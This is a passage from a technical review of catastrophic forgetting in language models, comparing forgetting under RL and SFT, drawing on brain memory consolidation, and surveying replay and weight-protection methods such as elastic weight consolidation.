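The most relevant new evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained two larger models on mathematics alone, using either GRPO for 200 steps or SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table gives scores before training and after each method.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 / 87.7 / 87.4 | 80.9 / 80.3 / 82.9 |
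| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
| Tool use | 30.9 / 4.1 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 9.3 / 52.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 / 36.4 / 37.0 | 39.2 / 34.3 / 38.7 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.8 / 0.0 / 29.1 | 61.2 / 0.0 / 60.2 |

SFT again did more damage, but GRPO also lowered the Qwen model's scores on instruction following, HaluEval and tool use by about seven points. Harmon and colleagues compared released models and saw similar amounts of forgetting from SFT and reinforcement learning. Some RL-only models in Yao and colleagues' study, such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, are clearer exceptions to the pattern of RL causing less forgetting, with large losses on TriviaQA.

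Format failures explain some of the differences. Both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval, where guessing alone should earn some points, so the grader probably couldn't parse their answers. HEAD-QA needs no written reply because it compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, and the same Qwen model's score on it did not fall. Likewise, Chen and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B went from a 41.6% win rate on a test of ordinary conversation to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle. The model is unlikely to have lost everything it knew about other subjects. Much of the advantage of on-policy training may therefore be that the model keeps answering in a usable form.

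But format doesn't fully explain the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, which don't depend on how the models answer. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

The starting model may also matter. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* began with models that already followed instructions, so a modest change was enough. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero began as base models and had to learn a new way of responding. In the simulation with two curves, reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the model has to make this kind of change. In Cheng and colleagues' table, GRPO harmed instruction following and tool use more in the base model than in the instruction-tuned one, although the two models differ in many other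 ways.

Longer training could cause more forgetting, because many small updates can add up to a large change in the model. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model trained with GRPO had solved on every attempt and retested them later in training. The model made at least one mistake in 21% of the checks. With eight attempts per problem, a model with a constant 97% chance of success would slip about as often, so this result doesn't necessarily show steady forgetting.

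The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the six tests in *RL's Razor* requires a model to produce an obscure fact from memory. MMLU comes closest, but it offers four answers to choose from. A model could keep its scores on all six and still lose many of the names and dates that TriviaQA tests. The claim that on-policy training needs little extra protection against forgetting is therefore well supported for skills and for recognising facts, but largely untested for recalling them.

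A direct test would repeat the oracle experiment in a language model. Researchers could collect many correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, then train one copy of a model on the solutions to which the base model assigns the highest probability and another on those to which it assigns the lowest. A third copy would train with GRPO for thousands of steps. They would save each copy at several points and compare versions with equal KL divergence from the base model. The comparison would use TriviaQA questions the base model answered correctly, with a few examples to show the answer format. If versions at equal distance had lost equally many facts, distance would explain the forgetting. If the GRPO copy had lost fewer, training on its own text would protect facts in some way besides keeping the model close to the base model. If the GRPO copy lost many facts while staying close to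 the base model, the rule would not extend to recall.

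## The case for copying how brains consolidate memory

Training a model on its own text limits forgetting as a side effect. Other remedies are designed to protect old knowledge, and many of them borrow from neuroscience. Their supporters argue that people keep learning for decades without losing most of what they knew, so the brain already has a solution to catastrophic forgetting that engineers should copy.

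People also forget, but less than simple networks do. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the two on the same task. People learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as "locomotive" and "banana". Once they knew the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

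### A fast store and a slow one

In the 1950s, a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM could barely remember new events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His older memories and his intelligence seemed intact.

Rats showed a similar pattern when researchers damaged the hippocampus at different times after learning. Rats with damage within a day of learning performed no better than chance, but rats whose damage came later did much better. If the memories had only faded with time, the older ones would have been weaker. McClelland and colleagues conclude that memories change their form or location over time, a process called systems consolidation.

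In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus records single experiences quickly and keeps similar ones apart. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and stores related things in overlapping patterns, which lets a person apply knowledge about robins to sparrows. The hippocampus then reactivates recent experiences, and each reactivation changes the neocortex a little. Eventually the person can recall the memory without the hippocampus, though in some people this seems to take 15 years or more.

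The cortex has to learn slowly because each experience is only one sample of the world. One of the learning rules that McClelland and colleagues analyse changes a connection of strength w by

Δw = ε(x − w)

where x is the joint activity of the two neurons it connects and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.5, each experience moves w halfway to the latest value of x, so w keeps jumping about. With ε = 0.01, w settles close to the long-run average, and its random variation has only about 1.5% of the variance. But a single experience then hardly registers, and it takes 69 repetitions to move w halfway to a new value. Replay can supply those repetitions.

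Repetition isn't enough, as McClelland and colleagues showed with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they taught it only that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly, it learned quickly but began to attribute those traits to other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but retained the old facts almost intact.

Two of the theory's claims have since weakened. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes rats that took weeks to learn where six flavours of food were hidden, then learned two new locations in the same arena from one exposure each. They remembered the new locations even after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Kumaran and colleagues now say the cortex must learn slowly only when new information conflicts with what it already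 stores. The division of labour is also less strict than the theory first proposed. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) cites work in which people learned patterns across events within minutes, possibly using the hippocampus.

### Replay in sleeping animals

When a rat runs through a maze, certain hippocampal neurons fire at particular places. When the rat later rests or sleeps, many of them fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. This replay mostly occurs during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of rapid activity that spread from the hippocampus to the cortex.

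*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment that tested whether ripples matter for memory. Rats learned which arms of an eight-arm maze held food. While they slept after training, researchers detected each ripple and cut it short with an electrical pulse. Control rats received pulses outside the ripples, so the stimulation couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The rats with interrupted ripples learned more slowly and consistently did worse than the controls.

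Other experiments also suggest that ripples and replay support memory. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites a study in which longer ripples improved memory and shorter ones impaired it. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026) reports that in recordings from inside the human brain, stronger and more precise replay during sleep was linked to better memory the next day. The evidence is still incomplete, because a pulse that stops a ripple may also stop activity other than replay. The effect also seems to depend on the animal's state. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024) found no memory impairment when they disrupted ripples in waking rats.

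Reactivating a memory may not be enough to protect it. In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does* (2025), people who reactivated a memory while awake and then encountered interfering material did worse on a later test. In an earlier study by the same group, interference after a nap did not have this effect.

### Connections that become harder to change

Synaptic consolidation makes individual connections between neurons more durable. Much of the evidence concerns dendritic spines, tiny bumps on which neurons receive signals. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes mice that grew new spines while learning to reach for food through a narrow gap. About half of these spines lasted eight days, an unusually high share, and mice that kept more of them performed better. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* adds causal evidence. Researchers used light to shrink the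 spines that learning had strengthened, which disrupted a movement the animals had learned the day before.

However, the brain doesn't protect every old connection. When the mice trained for longer, they also lost existing spines faster than usual, until the total number returned to normal.

Each of these ideas has a counterpart in machine learning.

| In brains | In machine learning | A difference |
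|---|---|---|
| The hippocampus replays experiences to the cortex | Replay mixes old or self-generated examples into new training | Brains mainly replay recent experiences, while developers replay old material |
| Synaptic consolidation stabilises some connections | Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights | Learning in brains also removes old connections |
| Fast and slow stores hold different memories | Adapters keep new learning apart from the original weights | An adapter doesn't gradually teach its contents to the original weights |

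### Language models with a sleep phase

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) take the analogy much further in *Language Models Need Sleep*. They compare current language models to people who can't form new long-term memories. A model can use what is in its context window, the text it is currently processing, but loses that information when the session ends. They propose alternating between a waking phase, in which the model takes in new text, and a sleep phase, in which it trains on text it generates itself.

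The model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates, so faster blocks hold more recent information. Before a fast block changes, the first part of sleep, called knowledge seeding, copies its information into a slower block:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet. The model in its current state serves as the teacher.
2. The student is a copy with the update applied and a small set of new weights, much like a LoRA adapter, in the slower block.
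3. Training changes only the new weights, until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's texts in similar words or with the same meaning.
4. The system then applies the update and clears the temporary weights added to the fast block during earlier sleep phases.

In the second part, called dreaming, the model reads a passage and writes several training texts based on it. To encourage unusual combinations, it activates a randomly chosen part of its network. The system keeps the texts likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model receives a reward for a text if the copy trained on it then does better on a test, so it learns to write more useful texts.

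Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, without seeing the passages again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage or on 200 passages together. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training texts.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
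|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without the random activation | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain disappears when dreaming, which builds on SEAL, is removed. The full method beats SEAL by only two or three points, and the random activation accounts for about one point. The benefit therefore comes mainly from having the model write good study material, a technique engineers had already used without the two-phase sleep cycle.

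Sleep also produced modest gains on other tasks. On a set of abstract puzzles, Sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. Each method had five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so the difference is three of the 40 attempts. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% originally, 76.4% after GRPO and 79.2% after Sleep. Without the added weights, Sleep still scored 78.2%.

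In the experiment most relevant to forgetting, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. But Behrouz and colleagues didn't test whether their models kept facts from pretraining, even after training them on mathematics.

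They also attribute catastrophic forgetting to limited capacity, which is why their method adds weights. But Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places are evidence against that explanation.

### Forgetting on purpose

Sleep may also help brains by weakening memories. According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning during the day strengthens connections overall and sleep scales them all back down so that the strongest stand out again.

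Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, applies this idea to outdated information in a model's context window. If a text gives a patient's blood pressure ten times, a model asked for the latest reading may give an earlier one. Xie's system, SleepGate, periodically looks for entries that later ones have replaced and gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. It then adds

b = β log r

to the score that determines how much attention the model pays to the entry. With β = 5 and r = 0.01, b is about −23, which reduces the entry's weight by a factor of about ten billion.

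SleepGate retrieved the right value 99.5% of the time with five competing values and 97.0% of the time with ten. None of the five alternatives exceeded 18%. However, the model had only 793,000 weights, and SleepGate changes what the model attends to in its context, not the facts stored in its weights. Choosing what to forget is also easier when a newer value clearly replaces an older one, but training on mathematics doesn't make a fact such as a painter's birthplace out of date.

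*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) goes further and argues that consolidation is useful for making discoveries, not for remembering. They fine-tuned language models on conversations and found no measurable benefit from rehearsing material from the same field. Their test could have missed an effect of up to about five points, so this is weak evidence against replay. Their evidence for discovery is also mixed. Combining material from different fields helped an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 5.6 points when the adapter was large enough, but the benefit didn't appear in larger models.

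### Where the comparison breaks down

A brain can't repeat its past experiences, so it needs some way to preserve them while it learns from new ones. But developers often still have their pretraining text and can mix some of it into later training. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the whole dataset is usually available in machine learning. The analogy fits better when someone fine-tunes a released model whose pretraining data is secret. The model can then generate its own material for rehearsal. Kumaran and colleagues mention a similar possibility for brains, in which the cortex produces patterns that reflect its existing knowledge while the hippocampus replays new experiences.

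Replay in the theory also solves a different problem from the one in reasoning training. The hippocampus repeats new experiences so that the cortex can learn them, but in reasoning training the new material is plentiful and the old facts are at risk. Kumaran and colleagues say it is still an open question which old memories the brain mixes in with the new ones. *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how brains keep track of many experiences over time. Neuroscience therefore offers developers little guidance on how to choose which old facts to replay, which is what they most need to copy.

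Reasoning training has no separate fast store either, because each update directly changes the pretrained weights or an adapter. This training may be more like practising a skill than remembering an event. If so, hippocampal replay may not be what protects old knowledge during this kind of practice, since patients with hippocampal damage can still learn skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

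Some evidence, though, suggests that narrow practice can also harm brains and that variety helps. McClelland and colleagues report unpublished findings by Merzenich that highly repetitive movements made neurons in the sensory cortex respond more alike and led monkeys and people to lose control of the limb. Therapy that mixed different exercises could correct the problem in both. This supports mixing other material into mathematics training, although losing control of a limb is very different from forgetting a fact.

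Another objection is that consolidation may keep the gist of a memory and lose the details. In the slow-learning rule above, the connection stores a running average rather than the individual experiences. An average is useful for learning what birds have in common but not for recalling one person's birthday. Brains may avoid this problem by leaving some memories in the hippocampus, and *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes one account in which some memories depend on it for life.

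Slow learning can preserve exact facts, since pretraining stores many of them in a language model's weights. But a method designed to capture the gist could lose them. One of the imitation rewards in *Language Models Need Sleep* is based on how many edits would turn the student's text into the teacher's. If a 20-token sentence has one wrong token, the similarity is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, even if that token is someone's birth year. The reward for matching meaning should penalize the error, but only if the model that judges meaning detects the wrong year.

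### Did biology predict these methods?

The dates make it hard to credit biology with the idea of replay in machine learning. Behrouz and colleagues trace experience replay, in which a program stores past events and trains on them again, to a 1992 paper by Lin. Wilson and McNaughton reported replay in sleeping rats in 1994, and complementary learning systems theory followed in 1995, although it drew on ideas that Marr had published in 1971. The 1995 paper also reasoned largely from artificial networks to brains. McClelland and colleagues saw that networks forgot when they learned new things quickly, and used this to explain why brains have two memory systems.

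The case for adapters is even weaker, because LoRA's main purpose was to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. EWC draws more clearly on neuroscience, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments it protected old facts much less than self-distillation did.

Imitating the brain more closely can also make a model worse at learning new material. Kim (2025), in *Teaching AI to Remember*, tested an image classifier that replays internal patterns instead of whole images, reasoning that brains don't recreate memories in raw visual detail. It forgot less than a version without this feature but learned new categories less well. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights further reduced forgetting but made initial learning worse.

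Defenders reply that an idea can be useful without being a prediction. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argue that intelligent machines could be designed in too many ways for researchers to search blindly, and that neuroscience can suggest which designs to try. Kumaran and colleagues cite DeepMind's Atari-playing system, the first neural network to reach human level across a wide range of Atari games. They say that experience replay was critical to its success and that their theory helped inspire the work.

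A more recent result also supports the theory. In the penguin simulation, the network applied a new fact to similar animals when the fact broke the usual pattern. Three decades later, Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts about invented towns did the most harm when the names resembled those of real towns. However, the theory's prediction came from a simulated network, not from observations of brains.

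A better test would use a feature of brains that engineers wouldn't otherwise have reason to copy. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays rare but important experiences more often than their frequency would justify. For example, a child who meets one aggressive dog needs to remember it even after meeting many friendly ones. The equivalent for a language model would be to rehearse obscure facts more often than their frequency in the pretraining data would justify. Researchers could train one model on mathematics with this kind of rehearsal and another with the same amount of randomly chosen rehearsal, then measure how many obscure and well-known facts each model still recalls.

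## Replay: rehearsing old material during new training

With replay, an update that makes the model worse at old material also increases the training loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the objective as

L = L_new + λ · L_old

where L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_old is the loss on the old material and λ sets how much the old material counts. A developer can get the same effect by mixing the two kinds of text. If a share r of the tokens is old, ordinary training minimises

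(1 − r) · L_new + r · L_old

which is equivalent to λ = r/(1 − r). A 5% share corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, and a 20% share to 0.25.

In a training run of one billion tokens, a 5% share of old text is 50 million tokens, or 2.5 million sentences at 20 tokens each. A 20% share is 200 million tokens, or 10 million sentences. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even the 20% share would cover only one in 74,000 of them.

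Replay also reduces the new material to 950 or 800 million tokens unless the developer makes the run longer. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions. Replacing 59 of them with replay reduced the largest drop across four other tests from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49.

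A larger share of replay isn't always better. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model with 10% replay learned more new facts than one with 30%, and also predicted old text better. When the model was trained 24 times on one fixed set of replay excerpts, it memorised them, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on other text rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing new excerpts for each pass avoided this.

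### What to rehearse

The obvious material to replay is the original training data, but most developers keep theirs secret. Marek and colleagues lacked this data when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, so they used text from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Training Llama to predict this text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it had to learn an unfamiliar mix of text.

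A model can also generate its own replay text before the new training begins. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including a report of a medical trial and an essay on Cinderella. They then penalised the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on these passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The OLMo text worked equally well with the same penalty, since the model only had to keep its old predictions about the text, not learn the text itself.

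Dark experience replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, stores the model's old outputs along with the old examples. Its loss is

L = L_new + α · average of ‖z_old − z_now‖²

where z_old is the list of scores the model gave to every possible answer when the example was stored, z_now is the current list and α is a weight. Suppose a model scored Italy at 5, Greece at 3 and France at 0, and now scores them at 5, 0 and 3. The probability of Italy is the same, so training on the word "Italy" would register no change. The squared distance is 18, so dark experience replay would pull the other two scores back.

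Storing every score is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, three million tokens of replay would need 300 billion scores. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) saved only the text and recomputed the original model's probabilities with a frozen copy. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from biomedical articles or engineering documents. During this training, each model also rehearsed responses to 9,600 general instructions. The table gives averages in percentage points.

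| What the model rehearsed | Gain on new facts | Fall on five old tests | Change on MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | −0.4 |
| Answers supplied with the instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 | −5.3 |
| Its own answers, as text | 15.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Its own answers, with probabilities matched | 15.5 | 2.4 | −1.3 |

The source of the answers mattered more than whether the model matched probabilities or only text. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on their own outputs.

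The last column, MMLU, matters most for factual recall because it is the only one of the five tests that mainly measures knowledge. The models' scores on it hardly fell without replay. The large losses were on tests that require a written response. Without replay, the models' median response to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, because the training answers were short. Replay therefore preserved the way the models responded, but this experiment gives little evidence that it protected their factual knowledge.

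### Choosing the most surprising items

Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, tested whether a small replay set works better if it contains the items the model finds hardest to predict. They measure surprise as

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. A text scores 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave every token 0.01. SuRe keeps the highest-scoring texts from each task, up to 2% of the whole dataset, and divides the space equally between tasks.

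SuRe also uses two LoRA adapters. Training updates a fast adapter on new and replayed texts. After each step, a slow adapter moves a little towards the fast one:

slow ← β · slow + (1 − β) · fast

With β at 0.995, the slow adapter moves 0.5% of the way each time, which smooths out short-lived changes. The finished model uses only the slow adapter.

Hazard and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence and measured its average accuracy at the end.

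| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 7.4% |
| Random replay | 69.1% |
| Surprise replay | 72.1% |
| Random replay with the slow adapter | 72.5% |
| Surprise replay with the slow adapter | 75.1% |
| Training on all tasks together | 76.3% |

Replay of any kind accounts for most of the improvement. Part of surprise replay's advantage over random replay comes from giving each task an equal share, which the random method in the table did not do. In a further comparison with 300 stored texts, random replay scored 70.6%, random replay with equal shares 72.3%, and surprise replay 73.0%.

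In these tasks, a model sorts texts into categories, so the results may not carry over to factual recall. A sentence about an obscure painter could have high surprise because the model learned the fact only weakly, or because it never learned it at all. Rehearsing facts the model never learned would teach it new ones, which can disturb similar facts it already knows. A developer who wanted to use surprise to choose facts for replay would first have to check which ones the model could recall.

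### Replay in released models

OpenAI used replay in InstructGPT, a 2022 model that it trained with reinforcement learning to give responses people preferred. In outline, the training maximised

reward − β · KL penalty + γ · average log-probability of pretraining text

so the model kept practising prediction of ordinary text while it learned to please its raters. According to Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, this partly reversed the damage that such training did to performance on standard language tasks. A developer could add the same term to RLVR. Unlike GRPO's KL penalty, it can cover text unrelated to the training questions.

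DeepSeek also mixed general data, some of it reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data, into the second SFT round for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 804,745 samples included 395,285 on mathematics, 211,129 on code and 177,812 general samples, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The general samples made up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the tokens, because they were much shorter than the reasoning traces. The last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage also included general requests, some of them factual questions.

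The general samples in R1's post-training might explain why it kept its recall in Yao and colleagues' tests while several RL-only models lost theirs, but most of DeepSeek's scores count against this. R1-Zero, which had no general data in its post-training, answered 30.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, about as many as the finished R1. The SFT round that introduced the general samples lowered the SimpleQA score by about three points, though it raised the score on a Chinese version of the test from 64.2% to 66.9%. DeepSeek reports no version of R1 trained without the general samples, so their effect remains unknown. They might also matter more for small models such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which lost far more recall than R1-Zero seems to have lost.

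A 2026 model used replay more deliberately. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes how the British company Locai Labs taught Welsh, British customs and command-line work to Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. The training data had three replay components:

- 8,200 responses that Nemotron wrote to chat and instruction prompts
- 2,060 of Nemotron's reasoning traces
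- 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original post-training data

Together they made up 22% of the samples and about 10% of the tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jupiter-N scored 94.0% and Nemotron scored 93.6%. Jupiter-N also followed instructions at least as well as Nemotron. Drayson credits replay for this, but reports no result for a 120-billion-weight model trained without it.

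The closest thing to such a comparison comes from trial runs on a Nemotron model with 4 billion weights. Its score for following instructions was 88.7% originally, 86.1% after training without self-generated replay and 88.2% after training with it. Its mathematics scores, in the same order, were 85.8%, 81.7% and 81.1%. Replaying chat and instructions thus seems to have preserved instruction following, which it rehearsed, but not mathematics, which it didn't. Drayson warns that other settings also changed between these runs. None of the tests measured factual recall in English.

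### Does rehearsing some facts protect the rest?

A replay set can hold only a small part of what a model knows, so its value for factual recall depends on whether it also protects the facts it leaves out. Chen, Geng and colleagues tested this by teaching 2,000 new facts to Llama-3-8B until it got all of them right, and then training it on something else.

In one comparison, the second training covered subjects such as mathematics, code and chat. Afterwards, the model could recall 40.1% of the facts without rehearsal, and 83.9% if it had rehearsed a tenth of them during that training. Even if it remembered every rehearsed fact, those facts could account for only about 6 points of the 44-point gain, so the other 38 points must have come from facts it never rehearsed.

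That is strong evidence that rehearsal protects more than the rehearsed facts, but the rehearsed and unrehearsed facts came from the same dataset and took the same form. Rehearsal may have preserved the model's general ability to answer that kind of question without strengthening each fact. This would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that retraining on half of a set of biographies restored recall of the other half. If so, a developer would need to rehearse many kinds of question but only a few facts of each kind.

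Replay worked less well when the second round of training taught other facts. In the hardest test, the model first learned random pairs of character strings. After it learned other facts, it remembered 13.5% of the pairs without replay and 41.6% when it rehearsed a tenth of the pairs.

Chen, Geng and colleagues also tried mixing in general text that contained none of the facts. They added twice as much of this text as main training data, either during the second training or earlier, while the model was learning the facts. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA facts that the model still recalled at the end.

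| Second training | No general text | General text in the second training | General text while learning the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts (LAMA) | 4.3 | 90.1 | 0.9 |
| New facts (EntityQuestions) | 40.5 | 91.5 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.4 | 2.8 | 31.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 87.6 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Code (EvolCode) | 54.4 | 75.9 | 93.5 |

Replaying general text protected recall almost completely while the model learned new facts, but it made recall worse during training on mathematics. This is the study's most discouraging result for developers of reasoning models, though it may not reflect lost knowledge. Recall was 9.4% after training on one set of mathematics problems and 87.6% after the other. The grading accepted only exact answers, so the model may have scored poorly because it started writing out solutions when asked for a name. Facts learned in a short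 round of fine-tuning may also be easier to lose than facts from pretraining, which a model learns alongside many kinds of text.

The results of these comparisons depend on when researchers measure recall. Palit and colleagues saw old facts disappear and return without replay, so a recovery during replay is convincing evidence that replay helped only if the same recovery doesn't occur without it.

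Cho and colleagues tested whether replay also protects tasks the model does not rehearse. They trained Qwen3-4B to judge the stance of a text and measured its accuracy on four such tasks, covering science, common sense and arithmetic. Average accuracy fell 4.3 points without replay and 4.0 points when the model rehearsed one older task. It rose 0.9 points when the model rehearsed stored examples of four tasks, and 1.1 points when it rehearsed examples it had generated for the same four tasks. The model learned the new task about equally well each time.

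Rehearsing a wider variety of tasks therefore seems to help. When Cho and colleagues trained the same model on medical questions, it kept 96.0% of its previously correct answers on the unrehearsed tests after rehearsing all four tasks, compared with 93.0% after rehearsing the better of two pairs. But the rehearsed tasks also included multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, and none of the unrehearsed tests requires a model to produce an obscure name or date.

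Replay also protects text from the rehearsed source more than other text. In *In-Cell Learning*, a model that rehearsed Wikipedia articles had a perplexity of 11.9 on Wikipedia articles and 46.0 on passages from stories. A model that rehearsed a broader collection had a perplexity of 13.6 on the articles and 35.2 on the stories. A developer who tests a model only on the kind of text it rehearsed will overestimate how much replay has preserved.

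### What an average can hide

Marek and colleagues ran the experiment closest to reasoning training. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The model forgot less with a KL penalty on old text than with ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, whether the old text was real or generated by the model.

However, they measured forgetting by the average loss on web text, which could barely change even if the model forgot most of its obscure facts. Suppose one token in a thousand completes an obscure fact, and the model's probability for each such token falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.3, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.0023.

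The same study found that replay can't prevent forgetting if a model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English. Kaplan and colleagues' model, however, learned a million facts about invented places with almost no loss. The two results are compatible because learning a language takes far more capacity than learning those facts. Marek and colleagues put a model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at least 3 billion bits for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Naming one of about 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so the answers to a million such questions would fill less than 0.3% of that capacity. Capacity is therefore more likely to limit small models with very long pretraining than large ones learning a modest number of facts.

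### Rehearsing the model's own mistakes

A model that writes its own replay text will include false statements. Whether rehearsal makes these errors more likely depends on how the developer uses the text. Suppose a model names the right birthplace for a painter 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. If the developer trains the model to match its old probabilities, the target is the same 70–30 split, so the mistake becomes neither more nor less likely. Training on many fresh samples has the same target on average.

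A single saved response is riskier because it has a 30% chance of naming the wrong place, and repeated training on it would push the probability of that answer towards 100%. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by using each saved response only once. Always saving the model's most likely answer would be worse for facts the model usually gets wrong, because it would turn a frequent mistake into a constant one.

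Filtering can remove some bad responses. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mixture of 17% medical data and 83% replay. The model wrote the replay instructions, and the researchers compared several ways of answering them, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Replay answers | MMLU-Pro |
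|---|---|
| Model before training | 46.74% |
| One answer from the model, unfiltered | 46.11% |
| The best of three answers, with the model as judge | 46.55% |
| The best of nine answers, with two other models also writing and judging | 46.73% |

The model scored 0.6 points lower with unfiltered answers, but still higher than with six of the eight public datasets that Ding and Wang tried as replay. The differences are small. The judges also scored qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and did not check facts against a source, so the gain from filtering may have little to do with removing false statements.

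Replacing the model's answers with more accurate ones from elsewhere can increase forgetting, since Shi and colleagues found that supplied answers caused more than twice as much of it as the model's own. A compromise would be to sample several answers from the model, check them against a reference and rehearse only the correct ones, which would keep the text close to what the model would write anyway.

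Replaying text that the model generates itself would still leave out many obscure facts, because a model left to choose its own topics mostly writes about common ones. If an obscure fact appears in one of every ten million texts that a model generates, a replay set of a million texts has only about a 10% chance of including it. To rehearse such facts, a developer would have to prompt the model for them specifically.

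## Protecting important weights and confining new learning to separate parameters

Developers can try to protect old knowledge by making the weights that matter for it harder to change, or by confining new learning to a small set of weights. These methods don't require old text in each training batch, so in principle they could protect facts that nobody thought to rehearse.

### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

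Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights on which earlier learning most depends. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Let A be the old data, B the new data and θ the list of all the model's weights. If A and B are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

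The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new data, L_B, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights. The most probable weights are therefore the ones that minimise

L_B(θ) − log p(θ | A)

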